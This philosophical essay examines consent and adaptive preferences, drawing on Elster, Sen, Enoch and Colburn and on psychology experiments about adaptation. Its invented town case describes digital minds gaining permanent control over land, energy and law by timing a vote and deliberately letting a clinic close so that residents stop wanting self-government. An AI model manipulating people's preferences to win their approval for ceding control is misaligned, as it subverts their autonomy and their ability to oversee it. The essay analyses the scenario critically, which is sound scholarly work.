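# Consent and adaptive preferences when digital minds can shape what humans want

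## Consent, adaptive preferences and minds that can predict and change them

Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a patient without consent commits battery. Doctors, lawyers and political philosophers use consent to tell acceptable arrangements from unacceptable ones, largely on the assumption that people agree to what they want. That assumption is less reliable when people's wants have adjusted to their situation. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it changed because of what was available to the person, without new evidence about the merits of the options. The assumption is even less reliable when the party making an offer can predict what the other side will come to want and influence it.

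Parents, advertisers and governments have always had some ability to predict and change what people want. Artificial minds far more capable than people might have much more of it. Most of the relevant philosophy is about people dealing with one another, often in hospitals or under oppression, so applying it to artificial minds takes an extra inference at nearly every step.

### What consent does

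In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) treats consent as a normative power, meaning an ability to change by one's own act what people may or must do. Promising is another such power, since someone who promises takes on a new duty. Enoch explains such powers by the values they serve. Consent serves autonomy, which means being, to a considerable extent, the author of one's own life. He argues that if a woman's yes or no made no difference to what others were allowed to do with her body, she would not be the author of the sexual part of her life, and that she would not really have property rights in her belongings if her consent made no difference to what others were allowed to do with them.

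Enoch concedes that this explanation is not very deep, because having autonomy and having the power to consent are so closely related. He also grants that consent has other uses, such as making trade possible, but he thinks those are contingent. The explanation does offer some guidance about where consent should fail. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber, however eagerly, does not transfer ownership of it. Mormon polygamy, which John Stuart Mill discussed in 1859, is a harder case. Mill condemned the practice but held that the state should not forcibly stop it, because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch faults him for treating that as decisive without asking what had shaped the women's wills. Enoch's own answer depends on whether injustice had shaped them.

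Medical ethics has the most developed account of when consent is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a person as consenting to another's doing a particular thing under a particular description, so agreeing to an examination for cancer does not cover whatever else the doctor has in mind. The usual conditions for valid consent are that the patient has the relevant information, including the risks and alternatives; understands it; has the capacity to make that sort of decision; and decides voluntarily, without anyone coercing or controlling her.

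The informed consent requirement lets a single patient overrule a group of specialists. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a transfusion that would save her life. A refusal also has to meet a lower standard than an acceptance to be binding. If a patient turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, his decision is not informed, yet current practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for anyone who wants to explain the whole requirement by autonomy, since an uninformed refusal hardly seems autonomous. One possible answer is that autonomy here means having the final say within a certain domain, even when one uses it badly.

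### Sovereignty and non-alienation

That solution relies on a distinction between two senses of autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter that concerns them when they have the final say on it. They have non-alienation to the extent that their life follows their deep commitments, the fairly stable values that structure it. The two usually occur together, because people who have the final say tend to use it in line with what they care about.

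Having the last word on a choice and living by one's own commitments are both valuable, but a person can have one without the other. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch imagines that he has committed to a diet for the sake of his health, the people he loves and the projects he wants to finish. A fancy dessert arrives and he is about to give in. If he eats it, he has the last word but acts against his commitments. If his son, who knows how weak-willed he is, takes the plate away while he protests, he loses the last word, though his life is then closer to his commitments.

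The same paper has an example closer to the problem of forecasting. Someone knows that their partner is more likely to concede a point after a good meal, so they wait until after dinner to discuss where to go on holiday, and she agrees to a destination she would probably have rejected earlier. Nobody has threatened her, lied to her or removed an option, and we can suppose that she will enjoy it more than the place she had in mind. Enoch still thinks the exchange falls well short of respecting her autonomy, and he asks anyone who doubts this to picture a relationship in which almost every conversation goes this way.

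Nudging means steering people's choices by arranging the circumstances, as when an employer makes a pension plan the default. Enoch argues that it can go wrong even when a person keeps both sovereignty (she has the final say) and non-alienation (she lives by her commitments), because her having the final say may not be why she lives by her commitments. He compares this with knowledge, which on some accounts requires that a thinker's belief be true because of her competence. If he is right, checking that people had the final say and that the result suits them is not enough to show that nothing has gone wrong.

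### The fox and the grapes

The standard illustration of an adaptive preference is the fable of the fox and the grapes, which the philosopher Jon Elster used as the starting point for his theory. A fox wants some grapes, finds that he cannot reach them, and stops wanting them, perhaps after persuading himself that they are sour. But being out of reach is no evidence of how they taste. Enoch makes the idea more precise by comparing this fox with others who behave much like him. A fox who eats something duller while admitting that the grapes are sweet has taken the best option left. A fox who learns that the climb would be dangerous and decides the grapes are not worth it has responded to information about risk. The preference is adaptive only if the fox comes to believe that he would not want the grapes even if he could have them. All of these foxes leave without grapes, so an observer cannot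 tell from their actions alone which of them has adapted.

### Digital minds and four advantages they might hold

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machine minds with conscious experiences, desires, and a capacity for reasoning and autonomous decision-making. Such a mind could matter morally in its own right. Some might be what the paper calls super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being from a given quantity of resources than a human can. A digital mind that bargains with humans might therefore have serious claims of its own, and its interests could not simply be dismissed. It is uncertain whether any existing system meets this description. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of theses put forward "very tentatively", says only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term systems are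 conscious to some degree.

In discussing engineered consent, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may build new digital minds with preferences chosen so that those minds will agree to protect human privileges. Two considerations incline them towards leniency. A programmer has to give the mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a mind built to be internally unified might have no buried inclinations for the chosen preferences to suppress. One can infer from their argument, though they don't claim it themselves, that these considerations do little to justify digital minds shaping the preferences of adult humans. Adults already have preferences that could be left alone, and they have plenty of buried inclinations.

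The later paper also provides a basis for distinguishing four advantages that digital minds might have over people they bargain with, although it does not group them this way.

One is forecasting. Bostrom and Shulman find it conceivable that an AI could build a detailed and accurate model of someone's inner thoughts and personality from easily observed public behaviour. Whoever had such a model would know how that person would answer an offer, and probably how the answer would vary with the wording and the day of the week. Forecasting alone doesn't change anyone's mind, but it lets the forecaster choose when to make the offer, as in the holiday example. A mild version of this may soon arise in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the prospect of patients refusing treatments that reliable algorithms or language models predict they would later be glad to have had.

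Powerful AIs might be able to change people's preferences as well as predict them. People might be easy to persuade, and Bostrom and Shulman also expect neurological technologies that give fairly fine-grained, direct control over human motivation. Preference shaping is deliberate or optimised influence by another party on what someone wants. It has good uses, such as helping people out of addictions. But Bostrom and Shulman describe a trap in which someone accepts a change in their motives without foreseeing its drawbacks, and the new motives make them unwilling to go back. The person's later satisfaction is then poor evidence that the change was good, because the change produced the satisfaction.

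Consent also requires understanding. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build one jointly and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side cannot detect a subtle flaw that the other has planted. Alternatively, the weaker side could design the bot and let the stronger side inspect it, provided the weaker side can design one capable enough for the job. Humans would presumably be the weaker side in a treaty with digital minds, and they might be unable to understand some part of the arrangement. This comprehension gap could remain even if the other side hid nothing, however well it explained the terms.

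Digital minds could influence human choices through wealth alone, without any psychological insight. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the other 99.99%. They suggest that the second option might be more than 90% as desirable as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the total so much larger. The figure is a rough judgement that they do not derive. If it is even roughly right, digital minds could offer a human community more than it has ever had by giving up a trivial share of their own resources. Even if the offer were honest and the people considering it were clear-headed, refusing would mean giving up a great deal of wealth.

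Good intentions may leave much of this problem unsolved. The informal essay *Consent across power differentials* illustrates why with a babysitter who wants to respect a child's wishes. The babysitter chooses the setting and knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in each one. The babysitter has therefore already influenced any sign of the child's wishes, perhaps unintentionally. An affectionate digital mind with an accurate model of a human population would be in much the same position.

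*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critical response to the 2023 theses, argues that ideas like consent developed among humans and other animals that evolved to resent coercion, and that much human cooperation may depend on there having been no very large differences in power. Once digital minds are stronger than people, it argues, people will be in the position that animals are in now. This is a fair reason to expect the concept of consent to come under strain, but it does not show that the concept becomes useless. Surgeons already know far more than their patients, and medical consent rules exist partly because of that gap.

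### The town

An invented case brings the four advantages together. All of its numbers are made up.

Suppose a group of digital minds offers all 10,000 adults in a town an income and medical care for life. In return, the digital minds would permanently take over decisions about land, energy and local law. They forecast that 40% of the adults would approve if asked today, and 90% after five years of free services. The digital minds publish these forecasts, which are accurate, and neither lie to the residents nor threaten them.

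Approval would rise from 4,000 people to 9,000, so if the population stays the same, at least 5,000 adults must come to approve. Their reasons could differ. Some will have gained evidence from five years of working clinics that the digital minds keep their promises, which nobody can be sure of today. Others may have adapted to life without much local politics and stopped caring about self-government, without learning anything new about its merits. The digital minds may also have shaped preferences on purpose, by choosing from a thousand possible packages of services the one with the highest forecast approval in year five.

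Some residents may not have changed what they value at all. They would still like both to govern themselves and to have good medical care, but the town's old clinic has since closed and they cannot face losing the new one. Enoch argues that people often consent to one thing rather than another, and that someone who picks the best of a bad set of options has not consented to having only those options. These residents would be agreeing to the transfer only as an alternative to life without a doctor. The 90% figure is the same whatever mix of reasons lies behind it.

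One reason to favor today's answer is that the residents would give it before the digital minds had influenced them. Another is that, on the medical model, the 6,000 who refuse do not have to prove that they are well informed. But the residents would be answering with very little experience of what the digital minds would do. Adaptation also affects their answer, since people who have had poor medical care all their lives may have stopped wanting anything better, and that could be part of why the offer doesn't appeal to them.

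Residents voting in year five would know the services at first hand, and their vote might well meet the usual conditions of information, capacity and voluntariness. Whether they would understand the transfer is more doubtful, given what permanent control over energy and law could involve. The digital minds would also have chosen the date of the vote because they knew what the answer would be. The residents would decide whether to make the transfer, but by approving it they would give up the final say over everything it covers. This would bind the 1,000 who still object, as well as anyone who approves in year five and regrets it in year eight. If the residents are to live by their own deep commitments, it is unclear whether those are the ones they hold now or the ones they will hold after five years of free services.

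The digital minds can ask now, when 40% of the town agrees to the transfer, or wait until 90% does. Which approval counts, and is either enough to make the transfer permissible?

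## Elster, Sen and Nussbaum on wants that adjust to what is available

The town's two forecasts resemble a problem Jon Elster raised for utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, which many utilitarians equate with people getting what they want. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British. He imagines that people preferred pre-industrial life while they lived it. Afterwards they preferred industrial life and wanted more of it, but they were less content because their wants had grown faster than their means.

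A utilitarian who knows only how people rank the two societies can't say which is better, because people in each society prefer their own. One who can add up satisfaction has to prefer the pre-industrial society. Elster finds this unacceptable. People were content before partly because they had never come to want anything else, and he thinks a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of welfare. He concludes that "ethics needs history", meaning that we have to know how people came to want what they want. If he is right, we can't settle the matter in the town by citing 40% approval today or 90% in year five unless we also know how the residents formed their opinions.

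### How the desire falls

Elster describes a process that starts when someone finds they cannot have something they want. Wanting many impossible things is hard to live with, and the tension sets off a process that the person neither notices nor directs. Elster suggests the reduction of cognitive dissonance as an example, using the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the way people get rid of uncomfortable conflicts among their attitudes. The desire weakens, usually because the missing option comes to look worse, and the frustration eases. Elster attributes this to a drive rather than a wish, because the person never decided to want less. The process also tends to overshoot, so people want less than they could get.

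Character planning starts from the same tension, but the person understands why they are frustrated and sets out to change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. People usually do this by finding more to like in the options they have. Elster's example is a man in an imperfect marriage, who can either dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster thinks the second approach can make people better off without any loss of autonomy.

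Learning is harder to tell apart from adaptation. Sen had discussed farm labourers who stay in the countryside although factories pay more, and he pointed out that someone who is reluctant to move may not always dislike the city. Suppose a labourer moves and comes to prefer it. Elster asks whether he has learned something about city life or just got used to it, and would test this by sending him back. A preference based on what he had learned would last after his return, so if his old preference comes back merely because he is in the countryside again, his preference for the city was adaptive. Elster admits that this test isn't conclusive, since some addictions would persist too.

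Adaptive preferences form in response to a restriction, whereas in precommitment people deliberately restrict their later choices because of a preference they already have. Some people, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Precommitment can turn into adaptation if a couple stay together for years and come to want to stay only because leaving has become so difficult.

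For digital minds, the most important contrast is between adaptation, which comes from inside the person, and manipulation by other people. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this deliberately. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that rulers can bring their subjects to hold convenient beliefs and values, but only as a by-product of behaviour that has some other aim. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects are content because they could not bear the frustration of wanting more.

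Elster also offers a formal test, "quite tentatively". When someone's options change, their preferences pass the test if there is no pair for which they strictly prefer x to y under the first set of options and y to x under the second. Changes between strict preference and indifference are allowed. In Elster's example, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than be free. Learning can also reverse a preference, so the test is informative only about people who have learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

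### Satisfaction as a measure of deprivation

Sen, an economist, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the idea for a different purpose, which is to judge how badly off people are. They doubt that people's satisfaction is a good guide to this, even when nobody has reversed a preference. A poor woman might tell an interviewer that she is doing fine because she gave up hoping for better food or medicine long ago, yet accept it at once if somebody offered it. Sen often describes deprived people as scaling down their hopes to survive, which may be sensible.

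Sen cites a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after the famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect so little that their condition did not seem worth complaining about, not because they were healthier. Part of the gap may be due to the question, since "indifferent" health is vague and a doctor asking about particular symptoms might have heard different answers. But most satisfaction surveys ask questions that are at least as vague.

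In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have too little experience to form the desire. On a measure that counts only desires, this person loses nothing by being unfree. The regime could even improve its score by becoming so harsh that the people who still want freedom stop wanting it.

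Satisfaction can also fall when people's prospects improve. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a 1940s study that found more frustration about promotion in army branches where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotion had given soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests that the soldiers may instead have stopped suppressing a wish for promotion that they had always had reason to feel. The finding is consistent with both explanations.

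Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women in India who accepted lower pay or a husband's violence as part of a woman's lot. She thinks giving up an ambition can also be harmless, as it is for most children who want to be great opera singers. To tell these cases apart, she needs a standard other than satisfaction, so she proposes a list of capabilities that everyone ought to have. By capabilities she means real opportunities to do or be something.

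In the town, this would be a reason not to rely on the 90% figure alone, even if every resident answered sincerely. One could also count how many residents can see a doctor within a week, and ask whether they could still change a local law if they wanted to. They might have excellent access to doctors but no way to change the law, and a high average satisfaction score would not show that difference.

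### What the preference is a preference over

As with the foxes, whether a preference has adapted depends on what the alternative is, and Enoch thinks philosophers often forget to ask. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and goes into philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law hasn't adapted, because she always had it. Her preferences have adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing.

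The same applies to the polygamous wives whom Mill discussed. A wife may prefer her marriage to staying single in that community and still think that a more equal society would be better than either. Enoch points out that taking away her best option without changing anything else would leave her worse off.

Elster's test can be applied to the town's choice among three arrangements: self-government with a working clinic, the transfer to the digital minds, and self-government without a clinic. Suppose one resident ranks them in that order. She opposes the transfer while the town's old clinic is open and supports it after the clinic closes, but her ranking hasn't changed. Her neighbour used to rank them the same way but now prefers the transfer to self-government with a working clinic. If he has learned nothing new about either, his new ranking fails Elster's test. Both vote yes in year five.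 To distinguish them, the ballot would have to include self-government with a working clinic, which is no longer on offer.

### Whether adapting is a defect

Even a preference that really has adapted may be reasonable. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. A preference passes his test if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects on it. The former musician's preference would probably pass. Enoch, who starts from Bruckner's definition of adaptive preferences, agrees that adapting is often a good idea and that someone who keeps chasing the unattainable seems irrational.

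People's reflections can adapt as well, which is a problem for Bruckner's test. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who has grown up believing she must obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. Colburn adds that her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation, because her society offers so little to independent women. If she then came to want to wash the dishes, she would sincerely endorse the new preference. Bruckner may be right that this preference would be rational, but her endorsement would still be poor evidence that the marriage suits her.

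Colburn locates the problem in covert influence, which is influence that could explain someone's preference only if it stayed hidden from her. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. They believe they want it because it is nice. If they learn about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may come to see the desire as an alien craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a sincere preference. Likewise, the fox cannot go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because he can't reach them.

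Colburn distinguishes adaptation from character planning more clearly than Elster did, because he argues that only adaptation has to be hidden in order to work. Calling adaptation unconscious would not be enough, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without conscious effort and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. Colburn admits that his account persuades only those who share his view that autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly.

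Digital minds could make one case from Colburn's footnotes much more common. Someone who has tried and failed to reform his own character might ask an expert in covert preference change to do it for him. He knowingly chooses to have the techniques used, even though they are hidden from him, so Colburn still counts this as character planning. By that reasoning, it would also be character planning if residents who wanted to stop minding about local politics asked the digital minds to change them. Publishing a forecast is much less open. A resident who reads that 90% of the town will approve doesn't learn why she herself will, so the influence on her may be as covert as before.

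Enoch suspects that adaptive preferences rest on reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to believe it, but the money isn't evidence of how many stars there are. A preference can be faulty in the same way. The teenager would be happier if she stopped wanting to compose, which may be an excellent reason to stop, but it has no bearing on whether composing is a better life than philosophy. Enoch acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether all such reasons are of the wrong kind. He also thinks that a person can be blameless for responding to them, and may be much better off for it.

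Enoch and Colburn disagree about whether the fox loses autonomy. Colburn thinks the change of heart damages the fox's autonomy because its cause is covert. Enoch sees some irrationality in it but no loss of autonomy, since nobody has wronged the fox. He then changes the fable so that the fox could have reached the grapes and was entitled to them, but Aesop took them away for the sake of the story. If the fox now comes to prefer not having the grapes, Enoch says, that preference is not autonomous, though the fox may feel the same in both versions.

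### When someone else chooses what disappears

In a variant of Aesop's fable, a digital mind might take the grapes away because it expects the fox to stop wanting them. Neither Elster nor Enoch discusses this case, so what follows is an inference from their views.

Suppose the digital minds could easily have kept the town's old clinic open. They forecast that approval of the transfer in year five would be 55% if the clinic stayed open and 90% if it closed, and they let it close for that reason. (These numbers, like the earlier ones, are imaginary.) If the closure turns nobody against the transfer, 3,500 of the 9,000 approvals depend on the closure. Perhaps 1,500 of these people would still rather govern themselves and have a clinic, but approve of the transfer as the best option left. The other 2,000 found it painful to want something they could no longer have, and they stopped caring about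 self-government without noticing.

The change in those 2,000 residents fits Elster's description of adaptation at every step, since it came from inside them and happened because it relieved their frustration. The digital minds also intended it. Elster could separate adaptation from manipulation because he thought rulers could not produce contentment by trying to. That is plausible for rulers who have to command or persuade, but the digital minds need only know which loss people will get used to, and then wait. The case is both adaptation and manipulation, because the clinic closed as part of the digital minds' plan and the desire then fell through the residents' own psychology.

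The classification matters because Elster thinks that one can condemn deliberate manipulation "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy, whereas adaptation calls for an inquiry into how people's wants arose. Foreseeing that wants will change is probably not enough to count as manipulation. A government that bans smoking in pubs may correctly expect smokers to miss it less each year, but it would want the ban even if they went on missing it, because smoke harms people's lungs. For the digital minds, the question is whether they would still have let the clinic close if they had expected approval to be the same either way. Residents cannot answer that by examining their own feelings, because they would need to know how the digital minds made the decision.

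The implications of Enoch's view are less clear. In his example, Aesop took something that belonged to the fox. If the digital minds owed the town a clinic, or had unfairly driven the old one out of business, the case looks much the same. If they merely declined to pay for a clinic they had never promised, it is hard to say what they took, even though they declined in order to influence what people wanted.

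The town could learn more by reopening the clinic before it votes. The 1,500 would presumably withdraw their approval straight away. The 2,000 might take longer, but if their preference was adaptive in Elster's sense, some of them should begin to want self-government again once they could have both it and a doctor. After a permanent transfer, reopening the clinic would not bring self-government back.

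## Experiments on how far people adapt to what they have

The 2,000 residents who stop caring about self-government once the clinic closes are invented, but psychology experiments give some idea of how readily people adjust in this way. Some experiments measure preferences by asking people to rate options or choose among them. Others measure well-being, usually by asking people how happy or satisfied they are. The two are easy to confuse, but someone who has become happy without a thing may still want it. None of the experiments involved digital minds, so applying their results to the town requires inference.

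### Liking what is likely to happen

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more when they expect it. In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. The survey began with a forecast, supposedly from a group of experts who had called the last four elections correctly. Its five versions ranged from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

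Republicans rated a Bush presidency as more desirable when they had read that he was likely to win, and they also rated Gore higher when Gore looked likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. They also seemed to rate Bush higher as his chances rose, but that trend was weaker and could more easily have been due to chance. People without a party showed no clear pattern.

A forecast of votes also tells readers how popular each candidate is, so these partisans may just have been following the crowd. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. Depending on the version, the change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students liked a large cut more, and minded a large rise less, when the change was likely. When the change was small, its likelihood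 made no difference.

In both studies, only the people with something at stake adjusted, although one might have expected strong feelings to protect people from this. The adjustment was limited, though. Students always rated a cut as better than a rise, and party loyalty affected the election ratings far more than the forecast did. Each person saw only one version, so the experiments compared groups and did not track whether any individual changed their mind.

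People seem to rationalize a change more once it takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the presidency of Donald Trump. In each study, people played up the advantages of the new situation more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before.

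In the town, the digital minds publish an accurate forecast that 90% of residents will approve of the transfer. If residents respond as the Republicans and Democrats did, reading even an accurate forecast will make some of them like the transfer more, particularly those who care about it. To make the forecast accurate, the digital minds would have had to account for this effect.

### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

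Jack Brehm's 1956 free-choice experiment led to a large body of work on preference change. In these studies, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, saying that people were easing the discomfort of having given up something good.

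Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 6 out of 10 and a radio at 4, but her ratings vary a little and on the first day she gives both a 5. Offered one of them, she takes the toaster, and when she rates them again she gives the toaster a 6 and the radio a 4. The gap has grown by two points, though she liked the toaster better all along. Variations in the other direction do not cancel this out over many people, because researchers measure the gap in favour of whatever each person chose, and people tend to choose what they already liked better.

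Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, replied that the mathematical proof behind this objection is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be rescued. They also noted that the gap appears in designs that should not have the flaw, such as experiments in which people choose blind. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid the problem and reached the conclusion in their title. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports the effect in seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk, which is some evidence that it starts early.

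*Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, however, describes an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly and found no change in their preferences after they chose. The meta-analysis is better evidence than a single null result, so choosing probably does shift preferences somewhat. But the older experiments must have overstated the shift, because part of what they measured was a difference in liking that existed before participants chose.

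### Defending choices they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found an effect they named choice blindness. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a researcher showed each participant two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the researcher secretly swapped the photographs and gave the participant the one they had turned down. Participants often did not notice, and went on to explain why they had chosen it.

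Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010) had people taste or smell two versions of a product and pick one, then switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

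Johansson et al. (2013) added a second round of choices between the same faces. People were now more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected but been led to believe they had chosen, and they rated it as more attractive even when they saw it on its own. This helps to answer Chen and Risen. These people had first preferred the other face, so their later liking for this one cannot have reflected the preference behind their first choice.

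These results make residents' own explanations less useful as evidence. A resident who says in year five that she approves because the digital minds have governed the clinics well may be sincere and still be wrong about what changed her mind. But the comparison is limited, because participants looked at the photographs briefly and had no reason to care which one they got, whereas most people would notice if their form of government changed. Residents may also have discussed the transfer for years, and a reason that has held up in argument is better evidence than one made up on the spot.

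### Getting used to illness and disability

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after something very good or very bad happens to them. In the best-known study of it, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978) looked at lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of how well people predict their feelings, cites the study as evidence that people adapt almost completely to most changes in their circumstances.

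This is too strong as a description of disability. The accident victims in the 1978 study were still less happy than the comparison group, and the researchers could not tell how much anyone's happiness had changed because they interviewed people only after the event. Panel studies are better suited to the question because they survey the same people year after year, including before they become disabled. They have found that adaptation to disability is often incomplete. The Happier Lives Institute itself cites a 2007 panel study by Richard Lucas as evidence that physical disability can lead to long-term declines in well-being.

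Even so, many disabled people are much happier than outsiders expect. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called this the disability paradox in 1999, and Smith et al. (2007) cite their work alongside similar findings about conditions such as paraplegia and Parkinson's disease. The finding is paradoxical only if the outsiders were right about what these lives are like, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's testimony as adaptation.

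There is good reason to doubt healthy outsiders' guesses about happiness during illness. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which Jason Riis and colleagues compared kidney patients on dialysis with healthy people. On a scale from −2 to +2, average mood was 0.7 for the patients and 0.8 for the healthy group, but the healthy people guessed that theirs would be −0.4 on dialysis. In another study, people with conditions such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy averaged 5.9 for happiness on a nine-point scale, which was not reliably different from healthy people's 6.3. The healthy people had guessed 3.9.

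Healthy people misjudge what it is like to live with an illness partly because they picture the illness and leave out the rest of a patient's day. They also tend to imagine becoming ill, which is worse than having been ill for years.

People can also overestimate how much they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) followed people with new disabilities in two studies. The participants expected to improve significantly in all three areas measured, but later reported little improvement. So one can't assume that people facing a loss are exaggerating how bad it will be.

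How well people adapt depends on the kind of loss. The Happier Lives Institute reports that people with chronic pain had lower life satisfaction than people with severe physical impairments, and that people adapt less to depression than to paraplegia. It suggests this is because pain and low mood keep drawing attention, whereas many disabilities do not. If that is right, losing control over local law should be easy to get used to, because most residents would go months without thinking about it. This would suit digital minds that wanted approval to rise, even if the loss were a serious one.

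### Losses that cannot be reversed

People seem to accept things more readily when they cannot change them. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) describe teaching photography to Harvard students, who each printed two pictures that meant something to them and were then asked to give one up. Some could change their minds over the next few days, and others could not. Over those days, the students who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, compared with those who could. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

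The students knew before they chose whether the choice would be final, so some may have chosen with more care. Gilbert and Ebert therefore repeated the experiment with 60 students and nine art posters, and waited until people had picked a poster before telling them whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 who could not exchange their poster had moved it up their ranking by about 0.7 of a place on average, while the 15 who could had hardly moved it. Yet when the researchers described both versions to other students and asked which they would rather take part in, most chose the one that let them change their minds.

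In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues studied patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Of the 71 patients they analysed, 41 had an operation that surgeons might later reverse and 30 had a permanent one. The patients filled in questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

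| Average score | After one week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms, so the patients with the permanent condition do not seem to have had an easier time physically. Smith and colleagues think the hope of recovery may have prevented the others from adapting, perhaps because adapting seemed pointless when their condition might soon end, or because they kept comparing their lives with the ones they hoped to get back.

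The study is small, with complete data from only 33 patients, and the researchers could not assign operations at random. Of the 30 patients whose operations were permanent, 18 had had cancer, compared with 7 of the 41 others, so some of the rise may have been relief at having survived. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but an adjustment can only do so much with so few people. The result is more believable because it matches the poster experiment, which randomly assigned who could make an exchange.

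Smith and colleagues remark that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one, and none of these results suggests that the patients with permanent colostomies preferred them to be permanent. The dialysis patients were in a fairly good mood, at 0.7, but thought they would be at 1.2 if they were healthy. People like this have adapted in how they feel, but as far as anyone can tell from their scores, they still want what they lost.

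### Adaptation, rating scales and mistaken guesses

There are at least three possible reasons why patients rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect. The patients may have adapted, healthy people may have been wrong about the condition from the start, or patients may use the rating scale differently. For example, a patient who gives her life 7 out of 10 may mean that it is good for someone who has been through major surgery, in which case her score could rise without any change in how she feels. *It must be awful for them* found that people's own health affects how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions on a rating scale, which gives this third explanation some support.

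People who have recovered from a condition ought to help here, because they know what it is like and are healthy again. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public for *Misremembering colostomies?*. They used the time trade-off method, which asks people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid a condition. The more they would give up, the worse they must think it is.

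Former patients valued life with a colostomy far less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did. Differences in how people use a rating scale do not easily explain this, since the valuations were in years of life, and a year means much the same to everybody. Simple ignorance cannot explain it either, because the former patients had lived with a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients relied on a theory of how the colostomy must have affected them rather than on memories of what it had been like.

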